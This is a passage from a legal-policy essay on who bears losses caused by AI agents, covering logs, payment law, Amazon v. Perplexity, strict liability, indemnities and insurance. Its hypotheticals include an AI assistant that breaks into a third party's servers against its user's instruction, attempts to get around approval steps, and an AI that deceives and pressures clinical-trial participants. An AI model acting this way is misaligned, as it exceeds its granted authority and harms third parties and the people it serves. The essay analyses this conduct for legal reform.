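A record helps most when the other side saw it before agreeing to the deal. The glove supplier could hold the dental clinic to an $8,000 order because it had never seen the $5,000 limit. If the AI agent had presented a signed mandate stating that limit, the supplier could not reasonably have believed the agent was allowed to spend $8,000. But if the mandate had allowed $10,000, the clinic would have to pay even if its manager had typed a lower figure into the settings.

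In a negligence case, a deployer can use its records to show that it granted the agent only the permissions it needed and checked its work. The same records may instead prove that the deployer was careless. If a log contains 40 earlier attempts to get around an approval step, the company had ample warning. If an employee approved 300 actions in ten minutes, or one every two seconds, the log is better evidence of poor supervision than of consent. Knight Capital's records included 97 emails that its staff ignored, and the SEC described them in its order against the company.

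Records can matter even more when a deployer and its supplier argue over a loss. Suppose the clinic pays for the gloves and asks its system provider for the extra $3,000. If the log shows that someone at the clinic raised the limit to $10,000 the week before, the claim will probably fail. If the limit was still $5,000 and the software let the order through, the clinic has a good case, unless the provider's terms exclude such claims. The dispute is harder if the clinic only wrote the limit into its instructions, because the provider could reply that it offered a proper spending control, which the clinic didn't use.

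The provider, which may be a defendant, usually keeps the log. A digital signature can show that nobody altered an entry later, but not that the provider recorded everything. A deployer with its own copy is in a much stronger position.

Records also help a company meet its duties to keep and disclose evidence, including duties under the EU's AI Act and revised Product Liability Directive. In American federal courts, a company must preserve relevant electronic records once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If it carelessly loses them, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets the judge order measures to remedy the harm to the other side. The judge may not tell the jury to presume that the lost records were unfavourable unless the company meant to deprive its opponent of them.

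A company that automatically deletes its AI agents' logs after 30 days may therefore avoid that presumption if it had no reason to expect a claim, but it will also have deleted any logs that could have helped its defence.

Records of authorization are much less useful against a stranger's claim. Even if Alice had signed a mandate allowing her assistant to do whatever was necessary to book the class, Z would still have its claim, because only Z can give permission to enter its servers. Evidence that the assistant disobeyed Alice wouldn't defeat the claim either, because it would show that nobody authorized the break-in, as Z alleges.

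Y could still use its records to show that it had taken care, or that a missing safeguard would have made no difference. But a claimant who has to find a human mistake often gains more from a complete log than the defendant does. For example, Z might learn from the log that Y had switched off an approval step a week earlier to speed up bookings.

### One purchase under three payment laws

Banks and their customers argued about authorization long before AI agents existed, because a payment the account holder never wanted can still carry the right password. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) describes American law on such disputes as largely settled. A user who gives credentials to someone else, human or AI, bears the loss unless the bank broke its own security procedures or knew the user had withdrawn permission. European law gives the bank's records less weight.

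Suppose the dental clinic tells an AI agent to spend no more than $2,000 on a sofa for the waiting room. The agent logs in to the clinic's bank account with credentials the clinic gave it and sends $5,000 to a legitimate shop for a sofa. The bank's records are accurate and complete.

For an American business, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which the states have adopted, governs wholesale transfers like this one. Under section 4A-202, a payment order counts as the clinic's if the clinic authorized it or is bound by it under agency law. Banks also commonly agree on a security procedure with their business customers, such as a password and a code from a separate device. The clinic could argue that it never authorized $5,000, but if that procedure was commercially reasonable and the bank followed it in good faith, the order counts as the clinic's own "whether or not authorized," and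 the clinic bears the loss.

The clinic would have trouble using the exception in Section 4A-203. It would have to prove that the order did not come, directly or indirectly, from a person it had entrusted with payments or from someone who got access through a source it controlled. Although the AI agent isn't a person, the order could be traced indirectly to the manager who gave it the credentials.

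The $2,000 limit would have helped if the clinic had given it to the bank. A bank can rely on section 4A-202 only if it also followed the customer's written restrictions on payment orders, as long as it received them in time and they did not conflict with its agreement with the customer. The bank did not have to honour a limit that the clinic gave only to its AI agent.

*Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014) shows that a record can matter a great deal under this rule. The bank had offered a Missouri company a system in which one employee would enter each transfer and another would approve it. The company declined in writing. Thieves then used an employee's password to send $440,000 to Cyprus, and a federal appeals court left the loss with the company. A business that turns down an approval step for its AI agent's payments could also have to bear the loss.

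If one of the dentists buys the sofa for her living room from her personal bank account, the US Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its Regulation E apply instead. A consumer who promptly reports an unauthorized transfer loses at most $50, and the bank must prove that a disputed transfer was authorized. But a transfer does not count as unauthorized if the consumer gave the means of access to the person who made it, unless she had already told the bank that this person no longer had permission. Under the official commentary, she is therefore fully liable when a relative or co-worker exceeds the authority she gave them.

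Arguing that software isn't a "person" to whom she gave access probably wouldn't help the dentist. If the AI agent is her tool, she made the transfer herself, and if the company behind the agent made it, she gave that company the means of access. JPMorgan Chase's October warning to its customers reflects the same result. Credit cards have a separate rule, which depends on whether the person using the card had actual, implied or apparent authority.

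If the dentist is a consumer living in Madrid and the limit is €2,000, the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) applies. According to the law firm Ashurst, a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it. If she denies consenting, the bank must prove that it authenticated the payment and recorded it accurately, and that no technical fault affected it. Even then, under Article 72, the bank's record that someone used her credentials is "in itself not necessarily" enough to prove that she authorized the payment.

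The dentist would argue that she consented to no more than €2,000. The bank would reply that she let the AI agent pay in her name. Osborne Clarke, another law firm, expects such disputes to focus on whether the user authorized the payee, amount and timing, and whether auditable evidence can prove it. On that approach, she has a good argument that she did not authorize the €5,000 payment. If she is right, the bank must normally refund her by the end of the next business day.

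The dentist could still lose. A customer who fails to protect her credentials through gross negligence bears the whole loss, and the bank may argue that giving them to an AI agent was grossly negligent. The bank would need more than its payment record to prove this. For online payments, banks must normally carry out a strong security check linked to the exact amount and payee. If the dentist approved "€5,000 to the furniture shop" on her phone, she will find it hard to deny that she consented. If the bank required no such check, she bears no loss from an unauthorized payment unless she acted fraudulently.

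Under PSD2, she can ask for a refund within eight weeks even for a card payment she did authorize, if the authorization didn't specify an exact amount and the shop charged more than she could reasonably have expected. Businesses have less protection because they can agree with their banks that Article 72 and the refund rule won't apply. EU negotiators agreed in November 2025 on a regulation to replace PSD2, but PSD2 still governs payments in December 2026.

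The difficulty in all three cases is what Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) calls an authorised agent with an unauthorised outcome. Most payment rules expect a bank to be able to trace a payment to an instruction, as Fintech News Singapore points out, whereas an AI agent may make hundreds of payments under one standing permission. Nydia Remolina put the resulting problem in the title of a paper that IMDA cites, *Agentic Payments: When is a payment (un)authorised?*

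UK regulators have given no guidance on who pays when an AI agent exceeds a customer's spending limit, according to Freshfields (2026). The firm suggests that they might borrow from the rules on fraud that tricks people into sending money to criminals. Under those rules, the victim's payment provider must refund the money in most cases, up to £85,000, and splits the cost equally with the recipient's provider. Similar rules for AI agents would spare customers an argument over records of what they authorized. But the rules suit fraud better than a purchase that exceeds the limit, where the shop delivers what it sold and nobody deceives the customer.

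These rules settle only whether the customer or the bank bears the loss. A refund would not cancel the sale, so the shop could still demand payment if the contract was binding. Goodwin sees more risk in disputes between users and the companies whose AI agents make payments for them.

Of the three laws, Article 4A gives a record the greatest effect, but only under strict conditions. The customer must agree to the security procedure in advance, a judge can reject the procedure as unreasonable, and the bank must follow any limits the customer has given it. Alice had little comparable protection when she accepted Y's terms of use.

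### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

An account holder's permission is often not enough for an AI agent to use a website, because the website's owner may object. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, a web browser with an optional AI assistant that can shop for its user. Users had given the assistant access to their Amazon accounts, but Amazon had told Perplexity to keep it out, both before and after the launch. Amazon also complained that the assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent, which would have let Amazon block it.

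*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) was a helpful precedent for Amazon in its case against Perplexity. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let a platform revoke another company's access even though users had voluntarily shared their login details. The company broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by continuing to access the platform after a formal demand to stop. In March 2026 a trial judge followed similar reasoning and ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon's store, although the order was on hold during the appeal.

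The Ninth Circuit cancelled the order on August 4. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) concluded that Perplexity had probably not "accessed" Amazon's computers. Comet runs on the user's own machine. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site, but only the browser communicates with Amazon. The statute applies to a person who accesses a computer, and Smith treated the assistant as a tool, so the person who accessed Amazon was the user.

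The court did not have to decide whether a user's permission overrides a website's refusal, because Perplexity itself had not gained access. Smith also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary shoppers criminally liable for helping Perplexity. But treating the user as the one who accesses the site also has a disadvantage for users, because Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, and its customers are the ones who agreed to them.

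The opinion is limited to the evidence in that case and does not address tort claims. Smith also left open whether a company might control an assistant so closely that the company itself gains entry. Z could argue that Y had that much control, because Alice sent her assistant to one document she was entitled to open, and the decision to break into Z's servers came from the system Y had built.

On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to the legal writer Yona. A software industry group supported the request, complaining that the ruling "creates profound uncertainty" about when the operator of an AI agent is responsible for it (MLex, *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). On September 10, the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to block Perplexity (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*,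 2026).

*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon then returned to the trial court, filing an amended complaint on September 21 that accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with Perplexity's own server logs. Amazon had also started blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, with a message that an unauthorized AI agent violates the conditions Amazon's customers accepted. Constantin notes that both moves rely on contract law, not hacking law. If the logs show that Perplexity did more than the appeals court assumed, they could matter more than any user's permission.

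### Protection for records and blame for clicks

Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said at a Reuters event in September that "audit trails tell the real story." Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, thinks this creates a de facto federal standard under which companies will need permanent logs of who authorized a task, what permissions they gave and what limits the system enforced. That goes further than Ferguson did, and his remark isn't a rule. An FTC investigator could just as easily use a good log to show that a company broke its promises.

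Some companies would like more in return for keeping these records, such as a legal presumption that they took reasonable care. The best argument for this is that companies have less reason to keep evidence that mainly helps the people suing them. Blycha and colleagues also argue that strict liability would discourage companies from using AI agents if they had no practical way to manage and insure the risk. Reliable records would help insurers judge that risk.

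A company chooses what its records contain. It can log every approval without ever testing whether the agent obeys a refusal. A presumption based on good records could still protect the company, and the victim would have to prove that the records were irrelevant.

Approval clicks could also make the user what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone," a person who takes the blame for an automated system they barely controlled, as the front of a car takes the force of a crash. A user who has approved 50 harmless requests in a row will probably approve the next one without much thought. Members of IMDA's group feared that each company behind an AI agent would rely on disclaimers, leaving the user with the whole burden. They wanted companies to explain an agent's limits in language users can understand, and not to exaggerate its reliability and then disclaim responsibility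 for its failures.

The approval button that Z says Y should have added could therefore become Y's best evidence against Alice. Suppose that, just before midnight, the screen had displayed "Allow the assistant to fix an access problem?" and she had pressed yes. Y would say that she had approved what the assistant did next, but most people would take fixing an access problem to mean logging in again.

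Payment law offers a sensible way to separate these cases. Article 4A protects a bank that relied on a procedure its customer had agreed to, and a seller that relies on a buyer's signed mandate has a similar claim. Y's position would be weaker because it would be relying on a vague question it wrote itself. A click should count against a user when the screen plainly stated what would happen, such as how much money would go to whom. If Y's logs showed that users approved nearly everything within a second or two, Z could argue that Y knew the button wasn't working as a safeguard.

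## Who should bear a loss that nobody was careless about

Suppose Z obtains all of Y's logs and finds that nobody made a mistake. The model's developer tested whether the model skipped asking for permission and told Y the results. Y added an approval button that worked in every trial. Alice read the screen before she went to bed. The assistant still found a way into Z's servers that none of them could reasonably have tested for, and Z lost $1 million.

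Under negligence law, Z would bear that loss. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, defended this starting point in *The Common Law* (1881), writing that "loss from accident must lie where it falls." Lawsuits cost money, so moving a loss from one blameless party to another increases the total. But Z gained nothing from the booking, while Y earned money from the assistant and Alice wanted a place in the class. IMDA's group left open who should pay in such a case. It thought several factors might matter, including who had benefited, what each company had disclosed and how reasonable it was to rely on the agent.

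### Dynamite, tigers and reservoirs

American law already holds people strictly liable, however careful they were, when an abnormally dangerous activity of theirs injures a neighbour. Weil's examples in *Your AI Breaks It?* are blasting rock with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. Weil would treat the development of the most advanced AI systems in the same way.

The argument for strict liability starts with the questions that negligence leaves out. If a driver hits someone, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver needed such a large car. Strict liability gives the driver a reason to consider those questions, because the driver pays for every accident. An AI company would likewise have a reason to consider whether to release a model at all, even after taking every standard precaution.

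Courts would struggle to apply this rule to Alice's assistant. Under the American Law Institute's current *Restatement* on physical harm, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it is not in common usage and creates a highly significant and foreseeable risk of physical harm even when everyone is careful. Z's loss is financial. Personal assistants are also becoming common, and Ramakrishnan expects even models with highly dangerous abilities to spread as more companies learn to build them. Courts have also generally refused to apply the rule to companies that sell dangerous things, such as guns, rather than use them.

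The rule would suit a developer that tests its own agents' hacking ability with the safeguards off, as OpenAI did before the attack on Hugging Face, because few companies do that and the danger remains even if they are careful. The rule is much harder to justify for a booking assistant, which poses no danger comparable to a tiger's.

Singapore's courts have applied the English rule in *Rylands v Fletcher*, a case about a burst reservoir, to activities such as welding and other hot works. Some members of IMDA's group compared an AI agent's unexpected behaviour to an escape of water, but others did not want to call AI agents dangerous things. The rule also covers only foreseeable kinds of damage. In *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994), solvent from a tannery seeped into a water company's borehole, and the House of Lords refused to hold the tannery liable because nobody could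 have foreseen that kind of damage. Under a rule like this, Z would not have to prove carelessness, but the parties could still dispute what was foreseeable.

Ryan Calo's doubt that American courts would impose strict liability on AI makers therefore seems justified. Calo also told Axios that the threat of negligence suits can push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security. A legislature could impose strict liability even if the courts would not, so the more important question is whether it should do so.

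### Would strict liability make AI agents safer?

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that negligence law rewards companies only for taking precautions that are already well established. Suppose Y could spend $3 million on research that would prevent five break-ins costing $1 million each. If no other company does such research, a court is unlikely to call Y careless for skipping it. Under strict liability, Y would have to pay for the break-ins, so the research would save it $2 million. This argument for strict liability is strong in the case of AI agents, because nobody yet knows how to make them fully reliable.

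Some members of IMDA's group worried that strict liability might instead lead companies to stop investing in safeguards, since it treats a company that invested in them the same as one that didn't. That objection is weak, because a company whose agents cause half as many accidents pays half as much in damages. Other members replied that being careful should not excuse a company that knew its agents were unpredictable.

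The worry about users is more serious. If Y always pays, Alice has less reason to write clear instructions or check what her assistant is doing. The law could let Y recover money from a careless user, but most users could not pay $1 million, and a company that sued its customers would lose business.

Ramakrishnan's worry that strict liability would make developers hold back useful abilities also applies to medical advice. If a developer had to pay whenever a reasonable diagnosis turned out to be wrong and the patient died, it might withdraw a tool that saves many more lives. Ramakrishnan thinks liability has probably driven useful vaccines off the market.

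Weil would deal with this by subsidizing useful AI directly. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy wouldn't change how a model responds to a particular risky question, because the developer would still lose money whenever an answer led to harm. This objection is right about diagnoses and other information but matters little for a break-in.

Another concern is that the exposure has no clear limit. A faulty toaster burns one kitchen, but one update to a shared model could make agents at thousands of companies fail on the same night. IMDA's group feared that companies would stay out of some markets rather than accept that risk.

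### Punitive damages for a near miss

Compensation cannot deter a company from risking a catastrophe if the damages would be many times what it could pay. Weil would therefore make companies pay extra for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse.

In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial has trouble finding participants, so it deceives and pressures people into joining. The drug harms 100 of them, at $100,000 each, for a total of $10 million. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected cost of $2 billion. Divided among the 100 people harmed, that would give each of them $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

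Current law is an obstacle to these awards because courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. The awards would be 200 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that awards more than about nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. A jury would also have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. Weil replies that regulators have to make the same estimate with less information, because they act before the system has failed.

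The method also depends on how many near misses occur for each catastrophe. If there are 1,000, punitive damages can account for harm up to 1,000 times what a company can insure, but if there are only ten, the limit is ten times. Weil accepts that regulators may have to approve powerful models in advance if near misses are rare.

### Narrower forms of strict liability

IMDA's paper describes several compromises between strict liability and negligence. Strict liability could be limited to high-risk uses, capped in amount, or restricted in how far down a chain of victims it extends. A "one-hop" limit might restrict liability to Z, whose servers the assistant entered, while a "two-hop" limit might also include the customers whose documents leaked. The group also discussed keeping negligence but requiring the company to prove that it was careful. That would help a victim who lacks evidence, but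 not Z, because Y can prove that it took care.

Most recent American proposals use the first kind of limit. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, summarizes its model bill in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). Only developers of the most powerful models would be strictly liable, and only for catastrophes, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The bill would not help Z. A broader New York bill would make developers of large models strictly liable when their systems injure people who were not using them, according to BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025). The bill was in committee in January 2026.

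*AI Insight Forum* (Arnold, 2023), a statement to US senators, proposed making companies strictly liable for harm from a model that pursues its own goals, copies itself elsewhere or alters itself. This behavioural test comes closer to Alice's case, although lawyers would argue over whether an assistant that breaks into a server to finish an errand is pursuing its own goal or hers.

The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026) would have courts presume that an AI system had whatever state of mind a human would have had in similar circumstances, according to BillTrack50's summary of the bill. The developer could escape liability by proving that the system met the standard of care for a human doing the same job. A committee set the bill aside for further study in March 2026.

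Rhode Island's proposal fits Alice's case best, because the break-in would clearly be wrong if a human assistant had done it. The developer would be liable for conduct like that, but not for every mistaken diagnosis. Legislators would still need to specify whether the rule covers purely financial losses.

### Who pays first

Z would gain little from strict liability if it had to wait years while Y and the developer argued over how much each owed. IMDA's group therefore considered making one party compensate the victim first and then recover the money from the others.

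Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the victim. The victim doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless or that the car was defective. The insurer can pay less if the victim was partly at fault, and the policy may exclude the owner's own injuries if the owner failed to install a software update that they knew, or should have known, was critical to safety. After paying, the insurer can claim the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The rule has had little testing because self-driving cars are still rare in Britain.

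The rule depends on compulsory insurance for drivers and on number plates that lead the victim to the insurer. Nobody has to insure a booking assistant, and Z might not know whose agent had broken in. The Act also covers only death, injury and property damage, so an exact copy of it for AI agents would not compensate Z.

A legislature would also have to choose who pays first. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that the leading AI laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, though companies that host or deploy their models may deserve a share. The laboratories have the most money and the most control over the model. But Y chose the tools and the approval step, and Z can identify Y more easily than the developer whose model Y licensed. Yao's test of who controlled the means also points to Y and the developer rather than to Alice, who only set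 the goal. Y is the better choice if it has insurance, but the developer is better if Y is a start-up with little money.

### When one of the companies is bankrupt

Suppose a hotel chain, rather than Alice, had deployed the agent that broke into Z's servers. The developer, the system provider and the hotel chain would all be strictly liable for Z's $1 million loss. Because nobody was careless, the court would divide the loss according to how much control each company had: 50% to the developer, 30% to the system provider and 20% to the hotel chain.

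Under several liability, each company owes only its own share. Under joint and several liability, Z can demand the full amount from any of them, and the company that pays can recover the others' shares. The difference matters when one of them has no money:

| Bankrupt company | Z receives under several liability | Z receives under joint and several liability | Final cost to the others under joint and several liability |
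|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $500,000 | $1 million | System provider $600,000, hotel chain $400,000 |
| System provider | $700,000 | $1 million | Developer about $714,000, hotel chain about $286,000 |
| Hotel chain | $800,000 | $1 million | Developer $625,000, system provider $375,000 |

The last column assumes that the solvent companies divide an insolvent company's share in proportion to their own. Where the law instead leaves that share with whichever company the victim sued, the hotel chain could lose much more. If the developer were bankrupt and Z sued only the hotel chain, the hotel chain would pay $1 million, recover $300,000 from the system provider and bear the remaining $700,000, even though its own share is 20%.

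American states disagree about which rule is fairer. Florida has abolished joint liability in most negligence cases, so Tesla owed only its third of the compensation in *Benavides*. California keeps it for economic losses such as medical bills, but each defendant pays only its own share for pain and suffering. Arnold recommends joint and several liability for AI, because victims rarely know which company was responsible and large companies can bargain over the shares among themselves.

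Someone has to absorb the bankrupt company's share, and the hotel chain, unlike Z, chose its suppliers and could have checked their finances and insurance. Joint liability is harsher on a small deployer that has to use one of a few large developers and can't negotiate. The Future of Life Institute's bill avoids that problem by exempting deployers and making only developers jointly liable.

### How contracts move the loss

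The companies can undo much of this division by contract, using indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's loss. Suppose the system provider has agreed to indemnify the developer, and the hotel chain has agreed to indemnify the system provider. Z collects $1 million from the developer, which collects it from the system provider, which collects it from the hotel chain. The hotel chain then pays for the whole loss, even though it had only 20% of the responsibility.

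Z still gets its money, because the indemnity binds only the companies that agreed to it. The indemnity protects the developer only as long as the other companies can pay. But it weakens the developer's reason to make the model safer, which was one of the main arguments for holding the developer liable.

Existing limits on unfair terms may not prevent this. Under Singapore's Unfair Contract Terms Act, which follows an English statute of 1977, a business can't exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and it can exclude liability for other negligent harm only if the term is reasonable. A term that requires a consumer to indemnify a business for its negligence or breach of contract must also be reasonable. These rules would help Alice if Y had been careless, but they don't clearly cover an indemnity for strict liability where nobody was negligent or broke a contract. A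 legislature that introduced strict liability would therefore need to add a rule on indemnities.

The Future of Life Institute's bill would make contracts unenforceable if they require others to indemnify a developer of the most powerful models. Arnold would limit such terms but let developers promise to protect their users. Some developers already promise business customers this kind of protection against copyright claims.

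Transferring risk to a user can be fair. Yao would give some weight to a waiver if the user understood it, it covered a specific kind of action, and it was proportionate to the risk. If Alice had clearly agreed that her assistant could spend up to $500 without asking, she could fairly bear the cost of a $400 mistake. Y's blanket statement that users are responsible for everything the assistant does would not meet these conditions.

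### What insurers cover

Strict liability spreads a loss best if the company that pays has insurance. According to Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026), many existing policies, including cyber insurance and general business liability insurance, cover AI risks. But insurers hesitate to cover large AI losses because they lack reliable data and fear enormous claims. Some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead. Anthropic is reportedly using some of its own funds to pay its $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

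Insurance cover for the same accident can therefore vary widely. General liability policies mainly cover injury and property damage, so Y's policy might not pay for Z's financial loss. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, also introduced optional clauses that exclude harm arising from generative AI. A technology company's professional liability policy is more likely to cover financial loss, but often only if the company made an error.

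Z may be better protected than any of the defendants, because a cyber policy often covers the policyholder's own downtime after a break-in. Mark Geistfeld, who leads the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, starts from this point in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026). He objects to the familiar argument that companies selling AI should pay because carelessness is hard to prove and they can buy insurance.

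That argument leaves out the insurance victims already have. Under strict liability, Z would pay for its own cyber policy, and Y would pay for another policy covering much of the same loss. Geistfeld argues that this duplication would raise the total cost of insurance and could leave potential victims worse off, unless strict liability made AI safer by enough to outweigh what it cost them.

The argument is strongest when the victims are also customers, because Y would pass the cost of its insurance on to them. It is weaker for Z. Z doesn't buy the assistant, so Alice and Y's other customers would pay for the extra cover. It is also weaker for people with no insurance of their own, such as some of those who lost money to identity thieves.

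Weil would make insurance compulsory and require more of it for more dangerous models. A company could release its model only if it found an affordable policy or raised enough money to cover the risk itself. This would solve the problem of bankrupt defendants, but it would also give insurers power over which models are released, and they may not be ready to use it. If they lack the data to set a price, they may refuse to cover safe products along with dangerous ones.

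### An AI agent with its own money

A more radical idea is to make the AI agent itself pay. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the following year, and in 2020 the Parliament said that AI systems should not have legal personality.

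Suppose Y gave Alice's assistant legal personality and a fund of $50,000. If only the assistant were liable, Z would recover $50,000 of its $1 million loss. Y could limit its losses by putting as little as possible into each fund, as some businesses do when they put risky work into companies that own almost nothing.

A legislature could require a larger fund or compulsory insurance, but it could just as well place that requirement on Y. It would then not have to decide what counts as one agent when Y runs thousands of copies of the same assistant and can delete any of them.

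The deterrence argument for legal personality is that a court could take the agent's money. This may matter one day for a system with no company behind it. Alice's assistant, however, needs money only to finish her errands, and it had already ignored her instruction to finish one. Taking $50,000 from it would have little effect unless Y had to replace the money.
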